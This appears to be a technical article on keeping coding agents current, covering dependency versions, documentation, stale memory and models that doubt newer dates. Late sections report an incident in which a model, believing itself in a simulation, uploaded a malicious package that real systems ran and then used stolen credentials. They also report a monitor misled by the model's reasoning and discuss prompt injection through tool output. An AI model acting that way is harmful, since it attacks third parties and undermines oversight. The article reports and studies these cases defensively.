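The vulnerability should appear in an independent database before anyone makes the exception. Otherwise an attacker could describe a malicious release as a security fix and get it installed without delay. A person should also approve the exception, since a release note can mislead an agent.

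A hook can apply both rules when an agent adds a dependency:

```python
from datetime import timedelta

def choose(releases, today, wait=timedelta(days=7)):
    usable = [r for r in releases if r.fits_project and not r.known_flaws]
    aged = [r for r in usable if today - r.published >= wait]
    return max(aged or usable, key=lambda r: r.version, default=None)
```

This function first discards releases that don't suit the project or have known flaws. From the rest, it picks the newest one that is at least a week old. If all of them are less than a week old, it picks the newest anyway, and the hook should then ask for approval. If no releases remain after the first step, it returns no version and a person has to decide. For an existing dependency, the function also needs a rule against moving to an older release, because that could break the code.

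### Repairing the code after an upgrade

A newer version may require changes to the project itself. In one JavaScript project, an upgrade of glob, a library that finds files by pattern, needed this repair:

```js
// glob 8
import glob from 'glob'
const files = glob.sync(path)

// glob 10
import { globSync } from 'glob'
const files = globSync(path)
```

Luo and colleagues built a benchmark, DEPBENCH, from 203 upgrades of this kind in five ecosystems. In each one, a bot had proposed a new version and a person had then changed the code to make it work. They kept a task only if its tests gave the right result in four situations:

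| Dependency | Person's repair | Updated tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | No | No | Pass |
| New | No | Yes | Fail |
| New | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Old | Yes | Yes | Fail |

The second and third rows establish that the upgrade causes a failure and that the repair fixes it. The last row ensures that an agent can't pass without upgrading.

The agents received the old project and a request to upgrade, but not the updated tests. The best combination, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, solved 100 of the 203 tasks, or 49.3%. With the same model, Codex solved 99 and Claude Code solved 70, so the harness made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 79 to 88, depending on the harness, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 53 to 57. Sixty-five tasks went unsolved by every combination. All three models now have successors, which may do better. The tasks exclude upgrades that need no repair, so agents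 should succeed more often on everyday upgrades.

Luo and colleagues had other models classify the 1,262 failures, sometimes in more than one category. In 36.5% of the failures, the agent had updated some of the affected code but missed the rest. In 31.5%, the code ran but behaved wrongly, and in 28.6%, the agent had misidentified the cause of the problem. These shares are approximate because the models agreed only moderately on their initial labels.

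An agent can misjudge a deliberate change, as happened in an upgrade of the database ArcadeDB. In the new version of its query engine, adding 1 to the largest number that a certain type can hold raises an error. Codex and Copilot CLI both wrote extra code to keep the old behaviour, so they failed the test for the new behaviour.

Another example suggests that the benchmark is sometimes too strict. A GitLab library changed its identifiers from `int` to `int64`. The same two agents made part of the change but converted the identifiers back to `int` in one place. Both repairs failed because the tests required `int64` throughout. But according to the library's migration guide, which Luo and colleagues quote, users can convert back to `int`. The agents' code might therefore have been acceptable in practice, and the true success rate could be somewhat higher.

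Luo and colleagues also wrote a short set of instructions for agents, called DepUpgrader. It tells the agent to:

- confirm the target version in the manifest and the lockfile, which records the exact versions installed;
- list each old call with its replacement, using documentation or installed code for that version as evidence;
- search the whole project for affected code, including wrappers around the library;
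- run the tests after the last edit, and search again for old calls.

With these instructions, Copilot CLI solved 115 tasks instead of 100, and Codex solved 105 instead of 99. Codex's gain could easily be due to chance. Luo and colleagues wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same tasks, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks. Still, the instructions take little effort to try and directly address the most common failure.

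### An order of checks

The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort. A hook can enforce steps 3 to 5, while the others depend on the agent's instructions or a reviewer.

1. Ask whether the project needs a new dependency at all. The standard library or a package already in the manifest may do the job.
2. Read the manifest, the lockfile and the version of the language runtime. If the project has to stay on an old version, use that version and record the reason.
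3. Get the list of releases from the registry itself, and confirm that the package exists. A separate search index may be out of date.
4. Discard releases that don't fit the project, have known vulnerabilities or are still within the cooldown. Allow an exception for a published security fix, which a vendor may also have a legal duty to install.
5. Install the chosen version by name with the package manager, then check which version was actually installed. For GitHub Actions, write the commit hash of the chosen release.
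6. If the version is new to the project, find every use of the changed APIs, repair them and run the tests. If the repair fails, restore the old version and report any known flaw that remains.
7. Leave later updates to a tool such as Dependabot, with the same cooldown, so that the version doesn't become outdated once the agent has finished.

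## Supplying current documentation and keeping it current

An agent that has installed the right version of a library still has to find out how to call it. The most direct source is the installed package itself:

```bash
python -c "import numpy as np; print(np.__version__); help(np.trapezoid)"
```

This prints the installed version, then the function's parameters and description. The output describes the version the project uses, as long as the command runs in the project's own environment. In Le-Anh and colleagues' experiment, source code from the installed library helped more than official documentation. But the agent has to know which name to look up, and an installed package reveals little about a remote service. For example, a client library may accept a setting such as `temperature` and pass it to an API that now rejects it.

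A documentation server lets an agent search a software maker's current pages. It usually works through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Google offers one for its developer documentation (O'Keefe, 2026, *Level Up Your Agents*). The server for Nuxt, a framework for building websites, lists version 4 pages by default, so an agent working on a Nuxt 3 project has to request the version 3 pages.

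Web search reaches the widest range of sources, including changelogs and bug reports, but its results mix pages for different versions. The remaining option is a short index in the project's instruction file that lists where to find each page of the right documentation.

| Source | What starts the lookup | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed package | The agent's decision, often after an error | One command | The agent doesn't know the new name |
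| Documentation server | The agent's decision | Tool descriptions in the input, plus the pages returned | Pages for the server's default version |
| Web search | The agent's decision | Several searches and long pages | Old or irrelevant pages |
| Index in the instruction file | The harness loads the index; the agent opens the page | A few thousand tokens (word fragments) in every session | An outdated index, or a page the agent never opens |

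The first three methods fail if the agent sees no reason to look. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found 3,033 occasions on which an agent searched, read or wrote documentation files in the project. Only 7.5% followed a failure, and only 1.3% involved an API reference. Agents mostly used instruction files and their own working notes. Gao and Chen could not observe agents reading web pages or descriptions inside source code, so the 1.3% figure understates how often agents look up APIs. Still, it would be unwise to rely on error messages to send agents to the documentation.

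### Getting the agent to open the documentation

Vercel, the company that develops Next.js, compared an index with a skill in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. A skill is a package of instructions and documents that an agent can load when they seem relevant. The tasks used new APIs from Next.js 16, such as `connection()` and `forbidden()`, that were missing from the models' training data.

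| Documentation | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Skill | 53% |
| Skill, plus an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The agent never opened the skill in 56% of cases. With an explicit instruction, it opened the skill more than 95% of the time, but the results depended on the wording. In one task, the agent was told to open the skill first, and it wrote a correct page but did not change the project's settings file, which the feature also needed. It got both right when told to explore the project first.

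The index named files in a local copy of the documentation, roughly like this:

```text
root: ./.next-docs
01-app/01-getting-started: 01-installation.mdx, 02-project-structure.mdx
```

Vercel compressed the index from 40 KB to 8 KB without losing any passes. It also told the agent to prefer retrieved documentation over its training knowledge, so the 100% pass rate reflects both the index and that instruction.

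Vercel doesn't say how many tasks it used. The smallest number that fits all its percentages is 19, which would make the four scores 10, 10, 15 and 19 and put the index four tasks ahead of the best skill. Vercel was testing its own framework, but it had expected the skill to win.

Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, a larger comparison, also suggests that documentation helps. It reports results for 12 agents on 21 tasks in March 2026, with and without documentation supplied through AGENTS.md. The average pass rate rose from 64% to 88% with documentation. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100%, and Kimi K2.5 from 19% to 52%. These gains may be overstated. A note describes the results with documentation as "additional evals that passed", which suggests that these successes were added to the earlier ones. If so, an agent's score could never fall, and a second attempt without documentation would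 also have raised it.

The newest models may need less supplied documentation. Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations* includes models released in November 2026, and its 11 agents solved between 81% and 100% of the Nuxt tasks. The evaluation doesn't specify what documentation the agents had, so it's unclear how much the models remembered and how much they looked up.

Next.js has since retired its skills for general framework knowledge and removed the documentation tools from its MCP server. From version 16.2, the package contains its own documentation, and upgrading the package replaces it:

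```text
node_modules/next/dist/docs/
```

From version 16.3, the development server also writes a short block into AGENTS.md that directs agents to this folder, according to the Next.js guide for coding agents. The project keeps skills for multi-step jobs, such as moving an application to a new caching system. This arrangement largely solves the version-matching problem, but only for packages whose makers adopt it.

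Google had much better results with a skill. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) tested one for the Gemini API on 117 requests for Python or TypeScript code. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old client libraries:

```python
import google.generativeai as genai   # old library, counts as a failure
from google import genai              # current library
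```

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28.2% of the requests without the skill and 96.6% with it, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The two earlier Gemini 3 models passed only 6.8% without the skill, and the older 2.5 models improved much less with it.

The difference from Vercel's result is smaller than it looks. Google's test checked only whether the code avoided an old library, so code that didn't work could still pass. The runs with the skill also had the system instructions from Google's own harness and a tool for fetching web pages, while the runs without it had neither, so the gain came from the whole set-up. Given either result, a team still needs to check its logs to see whether its agent opens the documentation at all.

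### What documentation adds, and for which APIs

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) put the documentation directly into the prompt, so the agent did not have to decide whether to look it up. Nine models attempted 224 tasks on copies of four online services, which were Box for files, Slack for messages, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. A program compared each service's data before and after the run, and a task failed if there was any unwanted change.

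Adding the documentation for the right service lengthened the prompt from about 400 tokens to between 3,200 and 10,000, and raised the share of fully completed tasks by 7.0 percentage points. A second score, which gives more weight to tasks with many requirements, rose by only 2.4 points, which could be chance. So the documentation mostly helped agents finish the simpler tasks.

Documentation helped much more on tasks that involved hubs, a new way to organise shared content that Box introduced in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of most of the models. It raised the weighted score by 19.0 points on these 13 tasks. On the other 35 Box tasks, it raised the score by 3.4 points, which could be chance. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but the difference is large, and it supports using tokens on documentation for new and changed APIs first.

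More documentation was not always better. When the prompt contained the documentation for all four services, about 22,300 tokens, the average score on Linear was 4.0 points lower than with no documentation. GPT-OSS-120B lost 14.9 points, while Grok 4.1 Fast gained 9.2.

One of the hub tasks shows how the wrong version of the documentation can affect an agent. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, had to create a hub and fill it with files from a folder. Pysklo and colleagues recorded the first and last cases below, which are abridged here. The middle case is hypothetical, because they didn't test old documentation.

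```text
No documentation
  PUT  /files/{id}                returns null
  GET  /collections               returns only "Favorites"
  result: no hub, but the agent reports success

Documentation from before July 2025
  GET  /collections               a documented request for a different feature
  PUT  /files/{id}                adds the files to "Favorites"
  result: no hub, and no error either

Current documentation
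  POST /hubs                      creates the hub
  GET  /folders/{id}/items        lists the files
  POST /hubs/{id}/manage_items    adds them to the hub
  GET  /hub_items?hub_id={id}     confirms the result
```

Old documentation could be worse than none here, because it would give the agent a documented way to do the wrong thing, and each request would succeed. Without documentation, the agent got an empty reply that should have alerted it to a problem.

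What the documentation contains matters too. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) found that a working example was the most helpful single item for an API the model had never seen. For an API that had changed, the signature and the descriptions of the parameters became especially important, because an example may not reveal what is different. *When LLMs Lag Behind* supports this: its authors traced 42.6% of execution failures to wrong parameters or invented behaviour. A signature and an example together did nearly as well as the full documentation, so a short entry is often enough:

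```text
np.trapezoid(y, x=None, dx=1.0, axis=-1)
Replaces np.trapz from NumPy 2.0.
Example: np.trapezoid([0, 1, 3], [0, 1, 3]) gives 4.5
```

The second line is easy to leave out, but it identifies the name the agent learned in training as the old one. Even with that line, a model may read the entry and still write the old call.

### How often to refresh a stored copy

Documentation kept outside the model can also go out of date. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) measured this with simulated company data on software licences. An agent answered 180 questions from stored copies while the underlying data kept changing. A wrong answer counted as a freshness error if it had been correct when the system last copied the data.

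One day after the system built the copies, the agent made seven freshness errors, with or without scheduled refreshing. After 28 days, it made four with refreshing and 45 without:

| Data | Refreshed every | Errors with refreshing | Errors without |
|---|---|---|---|
| User status and licence assignments | Day | 0 | 25 |
| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |

The contract terms were 29 days old in both cases but caused no errors because contracts rarely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that staleness depends on the refresh schedule, not the age of the cache. This is true if "age" means the time since the system first built the cache. The age of each record still matters, and refreshing works by keeping it low. The data were synthetic and only one model answered the questions, so the counts don't measure how common such errors are in practice.

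They also found that the risk depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change. A simple calculation gives the approximate size. Suppose a fact changes r times a year and the system copies it every T years. At a random moment, the copy is T/2 years old on average, so the chance that it is out of date is about

r × T / 2,

as long as the result is small. GitHub's checkout action had three new major versions in a year. A note of its latest version that someone updates monthly would be wrong about 3 × (1/12) / 2 ≈ 12% of the time, and a weekly update would reduce this to about 3%. For a single NumPy function, with a 1% chance of changing in a year, even a yearly update would leave the note wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

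Documentation for one fixed version of a library hardly changes, so the system should replace its copy when the project's lockfile changes rather than on a regular schedule.

### Replacing old facts in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions, and a new note doesn't automatically remove the one it contradicts. An ordinary retrieval system turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and returns the notes closest to the question. Two notes like these are almost equally close to a question about the NumPy version:

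```text
The project pins numpy==1.24.0 in requirements.txt.
The project pins numpy==1.26.4 in requirements.txt.
```

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, found that similarity could not identify contradictions as they arrived. On a scale where 1 means identical, notes that contradicted an earlier one scored 0.81 on average, and notes that repeated it in other words scored 0.80. A contradiction may change only one number, which alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

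Yadav's system, MemStrata, uses a fixed rule instead. It breaks each note into a subject, a relation and a value, for example "project", "pins NumPy at" and "1.24.0". When a new note has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system keeps the old note with its dates but no longer returns it in searches.

In four small tests with 20 to 30 changes each, a model that had to answer from ordinary retrieval gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% with MemStrata. But ordinary retrieval had little chance in this comparison, because Yadav removed every date and every word such as "deprecated" from the notes. Only the order in which the notes arrived showed which was current, and ordinary retrieval ignores that order. In an earlier version of one test, some old notes were labeled "[OUTDATED]", and one of the ordinary systems scored 14 points higher. Dates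 and labels may therefore provide much of the benefit with less effort.

The rule also depends on splitting sentences correctly, which worked for about 97% of the simple test notes but only about 44% of messier ones. All the answers came from a small model with 7 billion parameters. Yadav's company makes MemStrata.

For software, a note's subject has to include the version or the project. Otherwise a note that NumPy 2.0 uses `trapezoid` would replace the note that 1.26 uses `trapz`, although both are correct and a project on 1.26 needs the older note.

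### Changes that nothing announces

MemStrata can retire a fact only when a newer one arrives. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) studies cases in which the outside world changes but the agent gets no message about it. In one example, an agent looks up a friend's phone number, sends a payment and stores the recipient. The number later passes to someone else. The next time, the agent reuses the stored recipient and pays a stranger.

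One proposal, derivation-certificate memory, stores each answer with the facts it depended on and a way to check them. For a payment to a phone number, the check looks up who has that number now. If the result differs from the stored fact, the agent ignores the stored answer and works it out again. The check only reads data and needs no call to the model.

Ren and Zhang ran 700 tasks in simulated applications for payments, messages, music and files. The agent did each task six times. In half of the runs, they changed the data that determined the answer after the third attempt. The table gives success rates over the last three attempts:

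| Memory | No change | After a change | Cost per success after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.9% | 3.5 cents |
| Stored answers without checks | 83.4% | 18.4% | 6.3 cents |
| Stored answers with checks | 80.7% | 70.6% | 2.3 cents |

Unchecked memory was the best choice when nothing changed and by far the worst when something did. On tasks where the agent had to act, it acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts after a change, for example by paying the wrong person. The agent made this mistake once when it checked its memory and once when it had no memory.

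The figure of 18.4% is a worst case, because the researchers changed the answer to every task. In practice, only some stored answers go out of date. Let q be that share. Unchecked memory and no memory are equally accurate when

0.834(1 − q) + 0.184q = 0.724(1 − q) + 0.689q,

which gives q ≈ 18%. The same calculation with the bottom row gives about 5%. So on accuracy alone, checks become worthwhile once more than about one stored answer in twenty is wrong. A team should add them earlier where a mistake is hard to undo.

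These results depend on checks that the researchers wrote by hand for each type of task. They also had the model write its own checks for 87 tasks of other types. After a change, this agent succeeded in 55.9% of attempts, compared with 55.2% for an agent with no memory, so the gain was mainly in cost, which was about 23% lower. Checking also no longer saves money when an answer depends on a great many records, since rereading them all costs as much as starting again.

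Coding agents have an advantage here because many notes about a project are easy to check. One line would have caught the stale test command in pyflow's instruction file:

```bash
test -d tests/ifds || echo "AGENTS.md names a folder that no longer exists"
```

### Outdated instruction files

Instruction files often go out of date. Treude and Baltes, as cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), ran a checker on 356 repositories and found references to missing code in the instruction files of 23.0% of them. The share with outdated instructions is probably higher, because this kind of checker can't detect when a team has changed its conventions.

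The evidence on how often people maintain these files conflicts. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites another in which people had edited four in five sets of instructions. The two studies looked at different projects and possibly at different kinds of file. Active maintenance doesn't prevent files from going out of date. At Supabase, a database company, a skill file for agents listed React 18 as the dashboard's version for 13 days, although the team had already moved it to React 19. For 24 days, the Codex CLI repository contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

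*Codified Context* (2026) describes two cases in which outdated specifications led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one, the specification for a game's combat system named data fields that the developers had replaced, and the agent connected the damage calculation to the old ones. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. At the start of each session, the project now runs a script that compares recent commits with a list of which specification covers which files, and warns the agent when the code has changed but the specification has not.

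Xu and Wu tested a simpler remedy in their experiment with stale instruction files. They added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects, telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when code and documentation disagree, and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex CLI stopped rewriting working code. All 160 runs with the sentence passed their tests, compared with 89.4% without it.

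In all 40 projects, however, the file was wrong and the code was right. During a migration, the opposite is true: the file describes the new convention while most of the code still follows the old one. The same sentence would then lead the agent to write more old code. A team in that position needs to state the exception:

```text
Where this file and the code disagree, follow the code and report it.
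Exception: we are moving from print to logging. Use logging in new code.
```

The best protection may be to write less. An instruction file doesn't need to state the React version, because `package.json` already contains it. What remains should be mostly rules and reasons that the agent can't find in the code. References to other documents need a reason too, according to a guide quoted in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), because agents often ignore a bare path:

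```text
docs/caching.md
docs/caching.md: read this before you add or change a cache
```

Skills also need to be kept current. Schmid and McDonald warn that users have to update Google's skill by hand, so old copies could remain in their projects and do "more harm than good". Google Cloud gives each of its public skills an owner, who updates it when the product's API changes or the skill's test results get worse. A team can do the same for its own instruction files by naming an owner for each one and having someone review it whenever the build, the tests or the project layout changes.

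### Limiting which sources an agent can use

An agent that reads outside text can read text that someone planted to mislead it. A fetched page has little authority over the agent, because models give tool output less weight than instructions. The same text has much more authority if someone copies it into the agent's instruction file, AGENTS.md. It is safer to keep documentation in separate files and put only short, reviewed pointers to it in the instruction file.

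Documentation inside an installed package adds the least risk, since the project already runs that package's code. For other documentation, the harness can restrict fetching to a list of approved sites, such as the package registries and the official documentation of the project's dependencies. General web search is harder to restrict, so a team may want to allow it only for agents without access to passwords or production systems. Commands copied from a page should go through the same version hook and approval steps as any other command.

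Changes to instruction files and skills deserve the same review as code changes, including automatic changes made by tools. For example, the Next.js development server edits only its own marked block in AGENTS.md, and teams that prefer to write the pointer themselves can turn this off with `agentRules: false`. Stored notes need a record of their source and date so that, if a source proves unreliable, someone can find and delete every note that relied on it.

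## When a model disbelieves information newer than its training

An agent can have current documentation in its input and still write the old call. Researchers call a disagreement between a model's input and what it learned in training a context-memory conflict. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) sets out a way to test for one. The tester first gives a model M a question q by itself and takes the answer, M(q), as what the model learned. The tester then adds a context c that contradicts this answer and asks again. The new answer, M(c, q), can repeat the old one, follow the context or do neither. For the renamed NumPy function, the possibilities are:

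```text
q         Write a line that gives the area under the curve y(x) with NumPy.
M(q)      np.trapz(y, x)
c         NumPy 2.0 replaces np.trapz with np.trapezoid.
M(c, q)   np.trapz(y, x)        repeats what the model learned
          np.trapezoid(y, x)    follows the context
          np.integrate(y, x)    does neither
```

### How often models ignore a described change

*When LLMs Lag Behind* tested 11 models on 270 real changes to eight Python libraries: 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 modified ones and 97 new ones. All appeared in library versions released after December 2023, by which time the models' training data had ended. Each prompt described one change and asked for a short program that used it, and some prompts also included the full documentation. The researchers used another model to check whether each program used the change at all, then ran the programs with the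 library version that introduced the change.

| Help in the prompt | Used the change | Ran, of those that used it | Used it and ran, of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% | 58% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a self-check | 95% | 73.9% | 67% |

The published success rates of 42.55% and 66.36% leave out programs that did not reflect the change. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, includes them. Even these figures may overstate success, because a program can run without an error and still give the wrong result.

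The self-check was an instruction in the prompt to look for the old function, missing parameters and invented ones, and to rewrite the code if the model found any. Reasoning and self-checking together raised the success rate by about 7.5 percentage points, mostly because of the self-check. The study reports this as an 11% gain, which is the relative increase. A team can easily add such a check to an agent's instructions.

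With all this help, the models still failed on 976 of 2,970 programs. In 195 of these, they didn't use the change. They left it out in 82, used only the old API in 32 and mixed old and new calls in 24. Most of the rest used invented functions. The other 781 programs used the change but didn't run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures and invented behaviour caused 16%, while 47.9% had causes unrelated to the change, such as syntax errors.

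The study concludes that outdated patterns persist even when the prompt describes the update. But only 56 of the 976 failures clearly contained the old API, or about 6%. Old habits may also explain some of the omissions. For example, GPT-4o mini received the documentation for a function that was new in NumPy 2.0 and used its name for a variable instead:

```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)          # what the model wrote
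unique_values = np.unique_values(array)   # what the documentation described
```

This mistake is harmless, since the older function still works. Modified functions caused more trouble. Even with documentation, only 58% of the programs that used the modification ran, compared with 77% for replacements of deprecated functions. A modified function often keeps its name, so a model can easily write the parameters it learned in training. The replacements were also easier because many were old enough for the models to have seen them in training.

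All 11 models were small or old. Ten had between 1.3 and 34 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o mini, with a cutoff of October 2023. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents in late 2026 behave. Newer models seem to follow documentation much more reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task in the Next.js evaluation when it had the documentation.

### A correct version number mistaken for an attack

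In a test with models from late 2026, Sharma and colleagues used their hook to correct outdated version numbers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes treated the correction as a possible prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. It did this in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and in 2 Maven runs.

In one Maven run, the model wrote that the version number 2.5.252 for the H2 database "doesn't sound real". In a GitHub Actions run, it wrote that "v7 doesn't exist", although version 7 of the checkout action had been available since June. It usually accepted the correction eventually, in one case after comparing the suggested commit hashes with the official tags on GitHub, but in two runs it kept the old version.

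The form of the correction probably matters. The hook supplied an ordinary version number for Maven, but for GitHub Actions it supplied a commit hash, which looks like a random string, so the model could not recognise it from memory.

Claude Opus 5.5 received the same kind of corrections and never voiced this suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness. Claude Code tells the model that a hook rejected the action, and its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the model's input) says to treat hook feedback "as coming from the user". OpenCode returned the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, without indicating who wrote it.

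That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the two agents differed in both model and harness. Opus's reasoning may also have included doubts that the researchers couldn't see. They chose OpenCode partly because it supports models such as DeepSeek, whose reasoning they could read. Running one model with and without the label would settle the question.

The problem is hard to fix with training because a real correction can look just like an attack. Both appear in a tool result, mention something the model has never seen, and call for a change to its work. A model that rejects all such text is safer from attackers but can't use corrections from a hook or a compiler. If the model accepts all such text, anyone who can put text into an error message can choose the project's dependencies.

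A label from the harness helps only if nothing else can produce it. The harness has to attach the label separately from the tool's text, so that text on a web page can't gain authority by being formatted like a hook's output. The hook must also pass on only fixed wording and the names and versions it has checked. If it copied text from a release note, anything an attacker had written there would reach the model with the user's authority.

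The agent can also check a correction without trusting its source. These commands ask GitHub for the latest release of the checkout action and the commit behind it:

```bash
gh api repos/actions/checkout/releases/latest --jq .tag_name   # v7.0.1
gh api repos/actions/checkout/commits/v7.0.1 --jq .sha         # 3d3c42e...
```

If the answers match the hook's message, the release exists and the hash is right. The release could still be malicious, as the axios versions of March 2026 were, so the cooldown has to apply.

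### Mistaken beliefs about the date

Models also tend to place the present near the end of their training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this both by asking models for the current year and by having them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there". Continuing with "was" treats the year as past, while "is" or "will" suggests the present or future. The implied current year is the first one for which the present and future forms together are more likely than the past forms.

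Before instruction training, the year implied by verb tense across 13 models was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average. After instruction training, the year the models stated was also close to the cutoff, but it depends heavily on the examples used in that training. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those examples, a small model gave the current year as 2223.

Putting a date in the system prompt usually changed the year a model stated, but had much less effect on its verb tense. The researchers tried every year from 1900 to 2250:

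| Model | Stated the year in the prompt | Used verb tense that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |

Most of these years are far from any real deployment date, so the table may make the problem look worse than it is. When a prompt gave the year as 2029, one small model with data up to 2023 stated that year and used verb tenses that fit it. The study doesn't test whether a model that uses the wrong tense is more likely to doubt a new release.

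Some models have rejected the real date. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet access. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accused Karpathy of trickery when he said the year was 2025, and accepted the date once it could go online.

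In programming, this mistake can turn correct data into a supposed bug. In *Sonnet 3.5 is unaware of current date*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes a model that often "fixed" dates it took to be in the future instead of working on the actual problem. When the user insisted that it was 2025, the model sometimes wrote the date into the program, which might look like this:

```python
today = date.today()         # correct every day
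today = date(2025, 2, 14)    # wrong from the next day
```

Another user, in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, showed a Google model a log from 2026, and the model treated the date as a bug. Users in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* complained that the Gemini 2 models treated anything newer than their training data as a typo. These are individual complaints about older models, so they don't show how common the problem is or whether current models have it.

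### When a later date looks like a sign of a test

The same mistake can be dangerous if a model takes a later date to mean that its surroundings are fake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a case. Claude Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise in an environment that its prompt described as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the model access to the real internet.

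The model planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI. It recognised that doing this on the real internet would be an attack, but argued that its environment was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that issued the security certificates and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It published the package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

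In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic reported more reasoning of this kind. When researchers replayed part of the run and asked Mythos 5 how likely the target was to be real, it answered 5% and cited a "simulated clock". In another incident, a different model suggested it might be inside a "future-dated" replica of the internet. In a later simulated test, a model read that the date was 1 August 2026 but reasoned that the real year was 2025.

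A later date is poor evidence of a test. By Bayes' rule, on seeing one, a model should update the odds that it is in a test as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(later date | test) / P(later date | real use)

Real use always happens after the training cutoff, so the probability of seeing a later date in real use is close to 1. The probability of seeing one in a test can't be much higher, so a later date should leave the odds that the model is being tested about the same or lower them. A model that instead treats a later date as evidence of a test could mistake any real system for a test, and this error could become more likely as the model ages.

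More evidence may not correct the mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines a separate incident, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 noticed that GitHub and other sources all gave dates in mid-2026, and took their agreement as a sign of a careful simulation. But agreement between sources on dates or other data made up only 1% of the reasons it gave for thinking its target was simulated.

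The date was probably not the main cause of the PyPI incident either. In July, Anthropic called the model's belief that it was in a simulation arguably reasonable, given the prompt. By September, Anthropic blamed biased reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish the task. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the tool outputs one at a time judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgment that the systems were real.

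Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload. Adding signs that the systems were real raised the share of replies that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. Correcting the date alone would probably not have stopped the model.

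Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models took such actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

A false belief of this kind can also mislead the systems that monitor the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when it had no access to the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it had access.

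### Precautions and the evidence for them

The easiest precaution is to state the date. The harness should insert it at the start of each session, because a date saved in an instruction file is wrong the next day. For Opus 5.5, the text could be:

```text
Today is 5 December 2026. Your training data ended in June 2026.
Expect newer releases, dates and events. Check them before calling them errors.
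```

Work by van Adrichem and colleagues supports the first sentence, at least for the year a model states. The second follows from the cases above, but nobody has tested this wording. A stated date isn't always enough, since a model in Anthropic's simulated test dismissed the date in its input.

The date can also conflict with text the model's provider adds. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer told several models to act as if it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 did so, but GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, the date OpenAI had inserted. Another user report, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, describes a built-in prompt that gave GPT-5.4 a cutoff 14 months earlier than the published one. The model then would not state later facts with confidence. An operator can catch both problems by asking the agent for today's date and its cutoff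 before deploying it.

Corrections should carry a label from the harness that identifies their source. The evidence is the difference between Opus and DeepSeek, which may have other causes. Timing probably matters too. Anthropic tested reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A version correction is a different kind of message, but a hook has the advantage of delivering it just as the agent tries to write the file.

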